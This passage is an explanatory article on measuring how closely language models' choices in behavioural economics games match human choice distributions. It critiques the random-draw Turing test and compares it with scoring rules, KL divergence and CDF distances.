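# Comparing the choices of language models with those of human subjects: distributional tests in behavioural experiments

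## What is being compared when a language model takes part in a behavioural experiment?

Behavioural economists give people small decisions with exact payoffs, such as how to divide $100 with a stranger, and record what each person does. In the last few years, researchers have posed the same decisions to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These models write text by drawing one word or piece of a word at a time, so they can answer the same question differently on different runs. Researchers therefore ask each question many times and test whether anyone could tell the model's set of answers from that of human subjects.

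Mei, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *A Turing Test*, gave six classic games to two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 (which they call "ChatGPT-3" and "ChatGPT-4"), and compared the models' answers with records from tens of thousands of human players. Later studies reuse the games and the human records.

### The games

In the dictator game, one player receives $100 and decides how much to pass to a second player, who has no say. A player who cares only about money passes nothing, so economists read a gift as a sign of altruism. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) takes the average human gift, 28% of the money, from a meta-analysis (a pooling of many experiments).

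In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a split of a sum of money, and a responder accepts or rejects it. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. Mei and colleagues asked responders in advance for the lowest offer they would accept. A responder who cares only about money would accept $1, so economists interpret higher minimums as a sign of fairness or spite. In Bin Tareaf's pooled human data, proposers offer 40% on average and responders reject 16% of offers. Proposers presumably offer more than the 28% that dictators give partly out of caution, because their offers can be rejected.

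In the trust game, an investor with $100 sends any part of it to a banker, the experimenter triples the amount, and the banker returns as much or as little as they like. Economists treat the amount sent as a measure of trust and the amount returned as a measure of reciprocity, fairness and altruism. People send about half and get back 37% of the tripled amount, or about $1.11 for each dollar sent.

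Suppose four people play the public goods game, which researchers use to study free-riding and cooperation. Each has $20 and can contribute any part of it to a common pot, and each player then receives half of the total in the pot. A contributed dollar returns only 50 cents to the player who contributed it and $2 to the group as a whole. Each player ends with $40 if everyone contributes everything and $20 if nobody contributes anything, but whatever the others do, a single player earns more by contributing less.

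The prisoner's dilemma has the same tension in a two-by-two form. In the version that Mei and colleagues used, each player plays a "push" or a "pull" card. If both push, each gets $400, and if both pull, each gets $300. If only one pulls, that player gets $700 and the other gets nothing. Pulling earns a player more whichever card the other plays, yet both earn less if they both pull than if they both push. The pair plays five rounds, so each player can reward or punish the other, but the main comparison between people and models uses the first round, when there is nothing yet to react to.

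The bomb risk game has a single player, who decides how many of 100 boxes to open, one of which contains a bomb. Each opened box earns a point, but the player earns nothing if the bomb is in one of them. Opening n boxes earns n × (100 − n)/100 points on average. The average peaks at 25 points for 50 boxes and is still 24 points for 40 or 60. Opening fewer than 50 boxes counts as risk aversion.

Studies can use the same game with different payoffs or numbers of rounds. Bin Tareaf's prisoner's dilemma runs for ten rounds with payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1. In the same study's public goods game, each player receives 0.4 of the total pot, compared with 0.5 in the version described above. Human data from one version are therefore an unreliable benchmark for a model that played another.

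### Budget tasks and the consistency score

Each game yields a single choice that researchers can compare directly. In a budget task, they collect a series of choices and score how consistent the choices are with one another. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, gave GPT-3.5-Turbo sets of 25 tasks, each offering 100 points to spend on two goods at randomly drawn prices. The goods were a pair of risky assets, money now and money in a month, money for oneself and for a stranger, or meat and tomatoes. They also gave the tasks to 347 people in a parallel experiment.

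Suppose a shopper has 100 points to spend each day. On Monday apples cost 1 point and loaves cost 2, and the shopper buys 20 apples and 40 loaves. On Tuesday apples cost 2 points and loaves cost 1, and the shopper buys 40 apples and 20 loaves. On each day the other day's basket would have cost only 80 points, so Monday's purchase implies a preference for the first basket and Tuesday's implies a preference for the second. These choices are inconsistent because no stable taste produces both, and they violate what economists call the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP).

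The critical cost efficiency index (CCEI) measures how far a set of choices is from being consistent. The researcher multiplies every budget by the same factor and checks whether the choices still contradict one another when compared only with baskets that remain affordable. The score is the largest factor at which no contradictions remain. A score of 1 means that the choices fit some consistent set of preferences; the shopper's score is 0.80. *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) interprets a score of 0.80 as a loss of up to 20% of each budget through inconsistent choices.

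A high score on the consistency index does not show which preferences a player has. Somebody who gives every point to the stranger, whatever the price of giving, scores a perfect 1. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) notes that a coherent chooser may still have terrible goals, and that exact ties in cost can push the index to 1 even when the choices violate GARP. Average human scores are also close to 1. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) reports averages in comparable experiments from 0.881 to 0.980 for choices about risk and from 0.860 to 0.967 for choices about sharing. A model can therefore differ from people by being more consistent than they are, but only by a small margin.

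### Collecting a model's answers

Mei and colleagues sent each game to the models as a text message through OpenAI's API. Their dictator game prompt explains the split of $100 and ends with a request for one amount in square brackets, so that a program can find the number. Each answer came from a separate session, so earlier answers couldn't influence later ones. They usually collected 30 sessions per role, but collected 80 for the bomb risk game and 90 for the prisoner's dilemma. They tested dated snapshots of the two models because different versions under one product name can respond differently.

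The variation between sessions comes from random sampling. At every step a model assigns a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary, and the software draws one. Foster (2026) explains in *Do Language Models Mix?* that a setting called temperature rescales these probabilities. If a model gives "50" a probability of 70% and "30" a probability of 30%, the draw follows those figures at temperature 1. The probabilities become about 84% and 16% at temperature 0.5, and about 60% and 40% at temperature 2. At temperature 0 the answer is always "50". The experimenter therefore has partial control over how spread out the model's answers are, which complicates the comparison with human subjects when spread is one of the things being compared.

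Studies differ in the temperature they use. Mei and colleagues used 1, while Chen and colleagues used 0 for their main results. Wang and colleagues reviewed twelve published studies and found three at 0, five at 1, one at 0.7 and two that tried several values. They recommend the provider's default, and found that settings between 0 and 1 did not change the consistency scores of the four models they tested. That is reassuring about average scores but much less so about distributions, since at temperature 0 a model gives the same answer each time it receives the same prompt. Many newer models write out a long chain of reasoning before answering, so chance enters at every step of the reasoning as well as at the answer, and some providers accept no temperature setting.

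Experimental economists normally pay human subjects according to their choices, but nobody pays the model. Payment can affect people's choices. Foster cites work by Charles Holt and Susan Laury in which subjects became more risk-averse when real stakes were raised, but not when hypothetical stakes were raised. Wang and colleagues conjecture that payment matters less for models, because it exists to keep people from misreporting what they want.

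Some replies contain no usable choice because the model refuses or never names a number, and researchers discard them. In the dictator, ultimatum and trust games, Mei and colleagues discarded 1.33% of GPT-4's replies and 12.67% of GPT-3.5's without replacing them. In the other games, they kept asking until they had enough valid answers. Only four of the twelve studies that Wang and colleagues reviewed reported how many replies they had discarded. If a model refuses more often when it would otherwise make one kind of choice, the remaining answers are skewed, and readers cannot judge this risk without the refusal rate.

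A model's choices can also depend on the order in which the prompt lists the options. Foster had models play a two-action game in which, under one set of payoffs, neither action was better than the other. Google's Gemma 4, with reasoning switched on, picked whichever action came first in the prompt in all 1,440 replies. Foster had listed each action first in half of the prompts, so the pooled result was an even split that looked like random play. The answer format also affects choices. When Wang and colleagues replaced open answers with a multiple-choice list, the average choice shifted significantly in 55% of their combinations of model and game.

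Decision Models, a newer kind of system, return a probability for each of a fixed set of options instead of writing text. A single call therefore yields a whole distribution, which makes repeated sampling partly unnecessary. Saxena, Caccioli and del Rio-Chanona (2026) tested these models in *Decision Models as Scalable Economic Surrogates that Capture Human Variation*. The drawback is a coarser scale. For games with answers from 0 to 100, the researchers had to divide the range into ten bins, and they binned the human answers to match.

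### The human data

Most of these comparisons use data from MobLab, a company whose Classroom platform runs economics games for teaching. Walter Yuan, who wrote the paper with Mei and others, works there. The records cover 88,595 people in 15,236 sessions between 2015 and 2023. The players came from 59 countries, but 57% of the sessions took place in the United States, and three quarters took place in the United States, Canada or Poland. Most players were college or high school students, which Mei and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. The data mostly contain one observation per person, so they show how people differ from each other, whereas a model's answers come from repeated runs of one system.

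Wang and colleagues and Saxena and colleagues take their human choices in these games from the same MobLab records. The sample is very large, but it consists of students, who may not be typical of people in general. Meta-analyses draw on a wider range of subjects, which makes them a useful check. MobLab dictators gave away about $26 of their $100 on average, close to the 28% in the meta-analysis that Bin Tareaf uses. But an average does not show how individual choices are spread, and these comparisons depend on that spread.

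### Describing a set of choices

Take twenty imaginary dictators with $100 each.

| Gift | Players | Share of players | Cumulative share |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 5 | 25% | 25% |
| $10 | 2 | 10% | 35% |
| $20 | 3 | 15% | 50% |
| $30 | 2 | 10% | 60% |
| $40 | 1 | 5% | 65% |
| $50 | 7 | 35% | 100% |

The third column is the choice distribution, the share of answers that falls on each option. A bar chart of these shares is a histogram. The mode is the most common choice, here $50. The average gift is $26.50, an amount that nobody gave. Dispersion is how widely the choices spread. Researchers usually report it as a standard deviation, which is about $20 in this group. The last column is the cumulative distribution function (CDF), the share of players who gave a certain amount or less. Its value at $20 is 50%.

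GPT-4 gave exactly $50 in every dictator session that Mei and colleagues ran. Its mode matches the imaginary group's, but its standard deviation is zero and its CDF jumps from 0% to 100% at $50. Real human data look more like the table. In most of the games the MobLab choices have several peaks, and in the bomb risk game one of them comes from a distinct group who open a single box.

To compare dispersion across games with different scales, Wang and colleagues divided each standard deviation by the width of the allowed range and averaged the results over five decisions. The average was 0.231 for people and ranged from 0.030 to 0.218 across the four models.

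### Two reasons to compare

Some researchers want to describe how an AI system behaves. Mei and colleagues argue that people should understand a chatbot's tendencies before letting it make decisions, and Foster worries about firms that delegate bargaining or pricing to a model whose habits an opponent could learn and exploit. For this purpose the human data are a reference point, so a model that is more generous than most students has not failed.

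Other researchers want a model to stand in for human participants in surveys or economic simulations. For this purpose, a mismatch with human choices is a defect. Saxena and colleagues stress variation in particular, because differences between people help drive what happens in an economy. A simulated town in which every household makes the same choice will miss the effects of those differences.

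The same finding can therefore be good for one purpose and bad for the other. GPT-4's unvarying $50 makes it predictable, which a company might like, but also a poor stand-in for a classroom. Near-perfect consistency scores are a strength in an adviser, but Saxena and colleagues warn that frontier models often become too rational to represent ordinary people. They also reused a field experiment in which an estimated 25–30% of job applicants were not paying attention and chose at random. Almost none of their models showed this inattention. Inattention would be a flaw in a system that sorts customer complaints, but a faithful copy of those applicants would have to reproduce it.

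### From Turing's judge to a statistical rule

In 1950 Alan Turing proposed the imitation game, in which a human interrogator exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and has to say which one is the person. The machine passes if interrogators cannot do so reliably. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, ran the game with five-minute conversations. When GPT-4.5 was instructed to play a particular character, interrogators picked it over the real human 73% of the time.

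The judge in a Turing test can also be a machine. *Detecting the corruption of online questionnaires by artificial intelligence* explains that this is why CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep out automated visitors, are called "reverse" Turing tests. Mei and colleagues replaced the judge with a calculation. They used their records of many human players to work out how common each choice is among people. They then drew one choice at random from the model and one from the human records, and counted the one more common among people as the more human. Turing's interrogator could ask anything and follow up on a suspicious answer, whereas this rule uses only the two choices and how often people make each of them.

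## How does the random-draw Turing test work, and what does it reward?

Mei and colleagues run their test separately for each of eight decision roles: the dictator, two roles each in the ultimatum and trust games, and one each in the public goods game, the bomb risk game and the prisoner's dilemma. Each draw takes one answer from the model's sessions and one from the human records. The model wins if its answer is more common among people than the person's answer, and loses if it is less common. If the two are equally common, the draw is a tie, usually because the answers are the same. After 10,000 draws, they report the percentages of wins, ties and losses.

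A win rate means little unless we know what a person would score, so they also draw both answers from the human records as a human self-play baseline. Wins and losses should be equal in this baseline because both answers come from the same records. In the dictator game, 39.7% of comparisons were wins, 39.5% were losses, and 20.8% were ties. The small gap between wins and losses is noise from the random draws.

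### The formula

The random draws are a convenience. Saxena and colleagues calculate the win rate exactly. Suppose a role offers K options. Write pₖ for the share of people who choose option k, and qₖ for the share of the model's answers that fall on it. The chance of drawing option k from the model and option l from the people is qₖ × pₗ. Adding up the pairs in which the model's option is the more common one gives the win rate:

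W = Σₖ Σₗ qₖ pₗ 1{pₖ > pₗ}

The term 1{…} equals 1 when the condition inside the braces holds and 0 when it does not. Ties and losses need only a different condition:

T = Σₖ Σₗ qₖ pₗ 1{pₖ = pₗ}

L = Σₖ Σₗ qₖ pₗ 1{pₖ < pₗ}

The three numbers add up to 1, and setting q equal to p gives human self-play. The formula removes the noise of the 10,000 draws, but not the error from having only a few dozen answers from the model.

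In the prisoner's dilemma, a player cooperates by playing "push" and defects by playing "pull". In the first round, 45.12% of people cooperated and 54.88% defected. GPT-4 cooperated in 91.67% of its sessions and defected in 8.33%. Defection is the more common choice among people, so GPT-4 wins a draw only when it defects and the person cooperates. It loses when it cooperates and the person defects, and it ties when both make the same choice.

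- Wins: 0.0833 × 0.4512 = 3.8%
- Ties: 0.9167 × 0.4512 + 0.0833 × 0.5488 = 45.9%
- Losses: 0.9167 × 0.5488 = 50.3%

These match the published figures. For human self-play, the chance that the first person defects and the second cooperates is 0.5488 × 0.4512, or 24.8%. The reverse is equally likely, and the remaining 50.5% of draws are ties.

### Results for the 2023 models

Averaged over the eight roles, GPT-4 won 45.2% of its draws, tied 23.5% and lost 31.3%. GPT-3.5 won 30.0%, tied 24.7% and lost 45.3%. The human self-play averages were 39.5% wins, 21.1% ties and 39.5% losses. Mei and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 passes the test and GPT-3.5 fails it. Both models are snapshots from March 2023, many generations behind today's systems, so the figures are now useful mostly for understanding the test.

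The win rates vary a great deal from role to role.

| Role | Human self-play wins | GPT-4 wins | GPT-3.5 wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictator | 39.7% | 45.6% | 14.3% |
| Ultimatum, proposer | 39.6% | 66.1% | 34.9% |
| Ultimatum, responder | 41.3% | 38.8% | 23.9% |
| Trust, investor | 42.4% | 24.8% | 22.4% |
| Trust, banker | 41.3% | 53.0% | 52.5% |
| Public goods | 42.9% | 63.4% | 19.7% |
| Bomb risk | 43.7% | 66.0% | 61.7% |
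| Prisoner's dilemma | 24.8% | 3.8% | 10.5% |
| Average | 39.5% | 45.2% | 30.0% |

GPT-4 fell clearly short in the prisoner's dilemma and as the investor in the trust game. As the investor, it usually sent about half of its $100, which is close to the average amount that people send in pooled experiments. But few people choose that amount, because they tend towards the extremes, and GPT-4 lost 65.2% of these draws. It can therefore match the human average and still do badly on this test.

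GPT-4 was also slightly below the baseline as a responder, which Mei and colleagues count as comparable to people. Its most common minimum acceptable offer was $1, which fewer than a fifth of people would accept. Its answers had a second peak at $50, close to the most common human answer.

In the dictator game, GPT-4 gave exactly $50 every time, so its tie rate of 20.6% is roughly the share of people who gave $50. It lost 33.9% of the draws, so about a third of people made a choice that was more common than $50. They must all have made the same choice, because two choices that were each more common than $50 would together account for more than 41% of people. That choice was presumably to give nothing or next to nothing, since many human dictators do. GPT-4 therefore made the second most common human choice, and it still won more draws than a random person does. As a proposer in the ultimatum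 game, it also offered $50 every time, and it never lost because $50 is the most common human offer.

GPT-4's very poor score in the prisoner's dilemma depends on a fairly narrow human majority for defection. If 51% of people had cooperated instead of 45%, cooperation would be the most common human choice, and the same GPT-4 sessions would win 44.9% of draws and lose 4.2%. That would be one of the model's best results instead of one of its worst. The human sample is large enough for us to be confident that most MobLab players defect, but it is less clear that most people outside a sample of students do.

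### What counts as a pass

Mei and colleagues use the human baseline as the pass mark, and GPT-4 passes because it wins or ties more often than a random human does. Saxena and colleagues also compare models with human self-play, but count only strict wins.

Wang and colleagues use a more lenient rule, under which a model passes if wins and ties together make up more than half of the draws. Human self-play always passes comfortably because its wins and losses are equal, so wins plus ties come to (1 + T)/2, where T is the share of ties. This total averages 60.6% across the eight roles and is about 75% in the prisoner's dilemma. A model can therefore do much worse than a person and still pass.

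In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-3.5 won 10.5% of draws, tied 47.4% and lost 42.1%. Its wins and ties total 57.9%, so it passes under Wang and colleagues' more lenient rule, although it lost four times as often as it won. It fails under Mei and colleagues' rule. The verdicts are the same on the eight-role average, where its wins and ties total 54.7%. GPT-4's wins and ties total 49.7% in the prisoner's dilemma, so it narrowly fails even the lenient rule. A model passes that rule in this game if it cooperates less than 91.1% of the time, a cutoff about twice the human cooperation rate.

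The 50% mark makes more sense in a conversational Turing test, such as the one run by Jones and Bergen, because an interrogator would score 50% by guessing. In the random-draw test, a judge who tossed a coin whenever two choices were equally common would give the model half of the ties. Human self-play would then score exactly 50% in every game, so the pass mark would mean the same thing in each. Under this rule, GPT-4 averages 57% and GPT-3.5 about 42%. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4 scores 27% and GPT-3.5 scores 34%.

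I don't think the choice between the two baseline rules matters much, since both set the pass mark at human performance. But a claim that a model "passed the Turing test" in a behavioural game is hard to interpret unless it comes with the pass mark, and preferably the tie rate.

### Why the most common human choice wins

Whatever the pass mark, the win rate has a property that limits what it can measure. For each option k, let sₖ be the share of people who chose something less common than k:

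sₖ = Σₗ pₗ 1{pₗ < pₖ}

This number depends only on the human data. The formula for the win rate then simplifies to

W = Σₖ qₖ sₖ

So W is linear in q. It is an average of the fixed scores sₖ, weighted by the model's shares, so it cannot exceed the highest score. The model therefore maximises W by always choosing the option with that score, which is the human mode. If there is a single mode, m, everybody who did not choose it chose something less common, so a model that always picks it wins 1 − pₘ of the draws and ties the rest.

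A model that copies the human distribution exactly has qₖ = pₖ for every option, so its result is the same as human self-play: W = (1 − T)/2, which is always below a half. A model that always picks the mode scores higher, unless people choose all the options they use equally often. In that case every draw is a tie and both models have a win rate of zero.

The twenty imaginary dictators from the previous section show how large the difference can be.

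| Gift | Share of people | Win rate of a model that always gives this |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | 25% | 40% |
| $10 | 10% | 5% |
| $20 | 15% | 25% |
| $30 | 10% | 5% |
| $40 | 5% | 0% |
| $50 | 35% | 65% |

A model that always gives $50 wins 65% of draws. A perfect copy of the group wins 37.5%, ties 25% and loses 37.5%. Any shift from the perfect copy towards $50 raises the score but makes the model less like the group.

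Mei and colleagues point out that a model playing the modal human action can only win or tie. In *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*, Liang (2025) warns that Mei and colleagues' result needs careful interpretation, because always choosing the modal action maximises this measure of human-likeness. Saxena and colleagues give the same explanation for why some models seem more human-like than humans.

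Linearity also means that the experimenter can change the result by changing the temperature. The model from the previous section, which gives "50" a probability of 70% and "30" a probability of 30%, wins 65% of draws against the imaginary dictators at temperature 0, 47% at temperature 1 and 41% at temperature 2, although the model itself has not changed. Lowering the temperature would reduce the win rate of a model whose most probable answer was uncommon among people, because the model would give that answer more often.

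The scores sₖ also depend only on the frequency of each exact option, not on how close one amount is to another. A model that always gave the imaginary group's average of $26.50 would lose every draw, because nobody in the group gave that amount. It would do just as badly if it always gave $100, even though most people would say that $26.50 is a far more ordinary gift.

### Comparison with a proper scoring rule

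A scoring rule assigns a score to a forecaster's stated probabilities once the outcome is known. The rule is *proper* if the forecaster can expect the best score by stating the true probabilities. One well-known proper rule is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome.

We can treat a model's choice distribution as a forecast of what a randomly chosen person will do. The expected logarithmic score is then Σₗ pₗ log qₗ. It is highest when q equals p. The amount by which a model falls short of that maximum is the KL divergence of the model from the human distribution:

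D(p ‖ q) = Σₗ pₗ log(pₗ / qₗ)

Saxena and colleagues use KL divergence alongside the win rate. KL divergence is zero only for a perfect copy of the human distribution, and it is measured in bits when the logarithms are to base 2. The two measures behave differently in the prisoner's dilemma.

| Player | Cooperates | Wins | Ties | Losses | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy of people | 45.1% | 24.8% | 50.5% | 24.8% | 0 |
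| GPT-3.5 | 76.7% | 10.5% | 47.4% | 42.1% | 0.33 |
| GPT-4 | 91.7% | 3.8% | 45.9% | 50.3% | 1.03 |
| Always cooperates | 100% | 0% | 45.1% | 54.9% | infinite |
| Always defects | 0% | 45.1% | 54.9% | 0% | infinite |

A player who always defects has a cooperation rate 45 percentage points below people's, while GPT-4's rate is 47 points above it. Although the two are about equally far from the human rate, the player who always defects wins 45.1% of draws and GPT-4 wins 3.8%. The KL divergence is infinite for a player who always defects or always cooperates, since either one gives zero probability to a choice that many people make.

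*How Different AI Chatbots Behave* (2024) applied the test to five families of chatbots from that year. Some of the models cooperated in every session, as in the row for constant cooperation. They tied 45.1% of draws and lost 54.9%, as the formula implies. The test ranks these models below one that defects every time, although neither kind reproduces the mix of cooperation and defection among people.

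A researcher who wants to know whether a model reproduces the human distribution needs a measure that gives its best value to a perfect copy. This doesn't mean that researchers should replace the win rate with a proper score in every study. The two measure different things, and an infinite penalty for never using an option that some people chose is not very informative either.

### Bin width

In most of these games people can name any whole number of dollars or boxes. To measure how common an answer is, a researcher must decide which answers count as the same. Saxena and colleagues use ten bins, such as "0-9" and "10-19". A responder's minimum of $1 therefore counts as the same choice as a minimum of $9, while a gift of $49 falls in a different bin from a gift of $50.

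Decisions like these can reverse a result. The table shows the score of a model that always gives $40 to the imaginary dictators' partners, and the group's self-play score, when each gift amount counts separately, when neighbouring amounts are binned in pairs, and when they are binned in threes.

| Bins | $40 model: wins / ties / losses | Human self-play: wins / ties / losses |
|---|---|---|
| $0, $10, $20, $30, $40, $50 | 0% / 5% / 95% | 37.5% / 25% / 37.5% |
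| $0–10, $20–30, $40–50 | 60% / 40% / 0% | 32.75% / 34.5% / 32.75% |
| $0–20, $30–50 | 0% / 100% / 0% | 0% / 100% / 0% |

With separate options, $40 is the rarest gift in the group, and the model almost always loses. When the options are paired into bins, $40 shares a bin with the popular $50, and the model never loses. With only two bins, half of the group falls in each, so every draw is a tie and any model would pass under Wang and colleagues' rule, even one that picked at random.

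The third case is contrived, since real data would rarely split exactly in half, but wider bins do generally make ties more common, so a lenient rule that counts ties as successes becomes easier to pass. When bins are very narrow, as with answers recorded to the cent or consistency scores with several decimal places, many human answers occur only once. A model's answer that is very close to a popular one can then count as an answer no human gives.

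People's preference for round numbers makes this worse. A bin that contains $50 is usually much more popular than one that starts at $51, so moving the edges of the bins can matter as much as changing their width. It would help if studies reported the win rate under two or three reasonable ways of grouping the answers.

### Narrow models that pass

Wang and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that this property matters in practice. They tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and two much smaller models, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B. They collected 100 valid answers from each model in each of five roles: dictator, ultimatum proposer, ultimatum responder, player in the public goods game and player in the bomb risk game.

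GPT-4o passed in all five roles, DeepSeek and Qwen each failed in one, and Llama failed in two. Wang and colleagues conclude that more advanced models can behave like humans while less capable ones fall short, but their other measurements suggest a different reading. The table shows each model's passes and its dispersion, scaled to the allowed range and averaged over the five roles. The last column shows the number of roles in which the model's average choice differed significantly from the human average.

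| Player | Dispersion | Roles passed | Roles with a different average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.054 | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.030 | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.110 | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.218 | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| People | 0.231 | | |

For scale, answers spread evenly over the whole range would have a dispersion of about 0.29. Llama came closest to people in spread, and its average differed from theirs in the fewest roles, yet it did worst on the test. Qwen's average differed from people's in every role, but it failed only once. GPT-4o had less than a quarter of the human dispersion, but it passed every time.

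GPT-4o's answers show how this happened. As a dictator, it chose $50 every time. As an ultimatum responder, it set its minimum at $1 in all 100 sessions, significantly below the average minimum people set. Most people demand more than $1, but their minimums are spread over many amounts. Since GPT-4o passed, more than half of people must have chosen amounts no more common than $1.

The figures show that a model can have a perfect record on this test with almost no variation in its answers. Four models are too few, however, to establish a general relationship between dispersion and passing, and a wide spread does not guarantee similarity to human choices. Llama may have spread its answers over amounts that few people choose, a real difference that the test would detect. Averages that do not differ significantly are also not necessarily equal.

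Temperature cannot fully explain the models' differences in spread either. Wang and colleagues used each provider's default temperature, which was 1 for GPT-4o, 0.7 for Qwen, 0.6 for Llama and 0.3 for DeepSeek. The low setting may have contributed to DeepSeek's narrow spread. But GPT-4o's spread was almost as narrow at 1, and Llama was the most varied at 0.6.

Passing was also easier because Wang and colleagues left out the trust game and the prisoner's dilemma, which contain the two roles in which GPT-4 clearly fell short in 2023. GPT-4's published results would pass their rule in all five roles that they kept, with wins and ties ranging from 57.4% as a responder to 100% as a proposer. The fact that GPT-4o passed all five is therefore not evidence that it improved on GPT-4.

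They also applied the test to the consistency scores from the budget tasks, using human scores from Chen and colleagues' experiment. Each comparison drew one score from the model's 100 simulations and one from the human subjects. All four models passed, but simulated players who allocated their points at random failed, so the lenient pass mark does exclude some behaviour. In a conventional comparison of averages on the same scores, however, GPT-4o and DeepSeek were significantly more consistent than people in choices about both risk and sharing. The two results are compatible because high scores are common among people. A model that always scores near 1 therefore looks typical in any single draw, even though its scores are unusual as a group.

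In November 2026, Saxena and colleagues found a similar divergence with much newer systems. Language models won more draws than Decision Models but matched the spread of human choices less well.

### The case for testing typicality

Mei and colleagues reasonably defend their design by arguing that the spread in the human records is between-subject variation, because it comes from different people, while the spread in a model's repeated answers is closer to within-subject variation. A single person who played the dictator game thirty times might well give $50 every time, and nobody would take this as a sign that they were a machine. Mei and colleagues therefore regard a difference between the two distributions as uninformative by itself. Their test avoids the mismatch by taking one choice from each side and measuring how typical it is.

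*How Different AI Chatbots Behave* also argues that the test is suited to asking whether a model resembles a single human player, but not to comparing it with the whole human distribution. Wang and colleagues similarly recommend treating a model without a persona as the counterpart of a representative individual.

This seems right to me as far as it goes, and under this reading the mode's advantage is no longer a flaw. If the test is meant to show whether a chatbot makes the kind of choice that people commonly make, then a chatbot that always makes the most common choice should score highest. A company that wants its negotiating assistant to make unsurprising offers could sensibly use the win rate.

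Under this reading, however, beating the self-play baseline means being more typical than people are on average. Suppose each of the twenty imaginary dictators would repeat the same gift whenever asked. The win rate is then 65% for each of the seven who give $50, 40% for the five who give nothing, 25% for the three who give $20, 5% for the four who give $10 or $30, and 0% for the one who gives $40. These twenty win rates average 37.5%, which is the self-play baseline. Twelve of the twenty people beat it and eight fall below it, so falling below the baseline does not show that a chooser isn't human.

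Comparing the model's win rate with those of individual people would be more informative. A model with a win rate of 65% would match the top seven people, which is unremarkable for one person. A model with 0% would match one person in twenty, which is unusual but within the human range. Only a model that regularly made choices nobody makes would fall outside that range. The average alone does not show the difference between these cases.

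The defence also does not help researchers who want to simulate many people instead of one. Twenty copies of the $50 dictator would each look typical, but together they would leave out the five players who give nothing. Liang argues more generally that experiments on a model treated as a representative agent could reveal aggregate patterns but would offer little insight into how people differ.

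## How are two cumulative distributions compared?

The random-draw test does not measure how far apart two amounts are, so researchers who want to compare whole sets of choices and take distance into account usually use cumulative distribution functions (CDFs).

Suppose that in a dictator game 30% of people give nothing, 20% give $20 and 50% give $50, so the average gift is $29. Model A always gives $50, and model B always gives $29. Model C gives nothing in 30% of games, $20 in 50% and $50 in 20%. The table shows the share of gifts at or below each amount.

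| Amount | People | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 30% | 0% | 0% | 30% |
| $20 | 50% | 0% | 0% | 80% |
| $29 | 50% | 0% | 100% | 80% |
| $50 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

In the random-draw test, A wins half of its draws and ties the other half. B loses every draw because it always gives $29, which no human subject does. C wins 16%, ties 29% and loses 55%. Its win rate is well below the 31% in human self-play, although it is the only one of the three models that varies its gifts.

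### Reading a plot of two CDFs

A plot of a CDF has amounts on the horizontal axis and the cumulative share on the vertical axis. An empirical CDF, which is built from a finite list of answers, starts at 0% and rises at each answer by that answer's share, so each of 100 answers adds one percentage point. Many answers at the same amount produce one tall step, and a flat stretch means that nobody chose an amount in that range. The human curve in the example has steps of 30, 20 and 50 percentage points.

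If a model repeats one answer, its cumulative curve climbs from 0% to 100% in a single step, as A's does at $50 and B's at $29. Saxena and colleagues found a similar pattern when they plotted the share of applicants who would take a flexible job over a standard one as the pay gap changed. The human curve climbs gradually, while the language models' curves look more like single steps because a model that prefers one job tends to repeat that choice.

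If every person gave $10 more, the human curve would keep its shape and move $10 to the right. The horizontal distance between two curves therefore shows how much more one side gives at the same place in the ranking. At a height of 25%, for example, the human curve is at $0 and A's is at $50.

Two curves can also cross. B's curve is below the human curve up to $29 and above it from $29 to $50, so B makes fewer small gifts and fewer large gifts than people do. A crossing like this usually means that one group's choices are more tightly bunched than the other's.

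A's curve, by contrast, never rises above the human curve. For any amount, the share of gifts above it is at least as large for A as for people. Economists say that A's distribution first-order stochastically dominates the human one, which dominates C's in the same way. Dominance means "higher throughout", not "better", and it is a stronger condition than a higher average.

### The largest gap

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) statistic is the largest vertical gap between the two curves. With F for the human CDF and G for the model's, it is

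D = maxₓ |F(x) − G(x)|

A's gap is 30 points between $0 and $20 and 50 points between $20 and $50, so its D is 0.5. B's gap also peaks at 50 points, so its D is the same. C differs from people only between $20 and $50, by 30 points, so its D is 0.3. C is therefore the closest of the three models to people, although it loses most of its random draws and A never loses one.

A and B get the same score because D measures only the size of the largest gap, not its direction or how far it extends. The Kuiper statistic adds the largest gap in one direction to the largest in the other, as *A New ECDF Two-Sample Test Statistic* (Dowd, 2020) explains. It is 0.5 for A, whose gaps all go the same way, and 1 for B, whose curve crosses the human one. D also depends only on the order of the choices. If the top gift were $5,000 instead of $50 for both people and A, D would still be 0.5.

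Differences near the ends of the range rarely affect D, because both curves start at 0% and finish at 100%, which leaves little room for a large gap there. D is not especially powerful at detecting differences in the middle either. Dowd repeatedly drew two samples of 50 from bell-shaped distributions and recorded how often each test detected the difference between them. When only the averages differed, KS and Kuiper did worse than the other tests. When only the spreads differed, Kuiper did fairly well, but KS still did worse than the others.

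### Adding up the gaps

The Wasserstein-1 distance is the area between the two curves:

W₁ = ∫ |F(x) − G(x)| dx

When choices fall on a list of amounts a₁ < a₂ < … < a_K, the area is a sum of rectangles. *ChronoCulture* (2026), a study of models' answers to cultural surveys, gives it in this form:

W₁ = Σⱼ |F(aⱼ) − G(aⱼ)| × (aⱼ₊₁ − aⱼ)

- Model A: 0.3 × $20 + 0.5 × $30 = $21
- Model B: 0.3 × $20 + 0.5 × $9 + 0.5 × $21 = $21
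- Model C: 0 × $20 + 0.3 × $30 = $9

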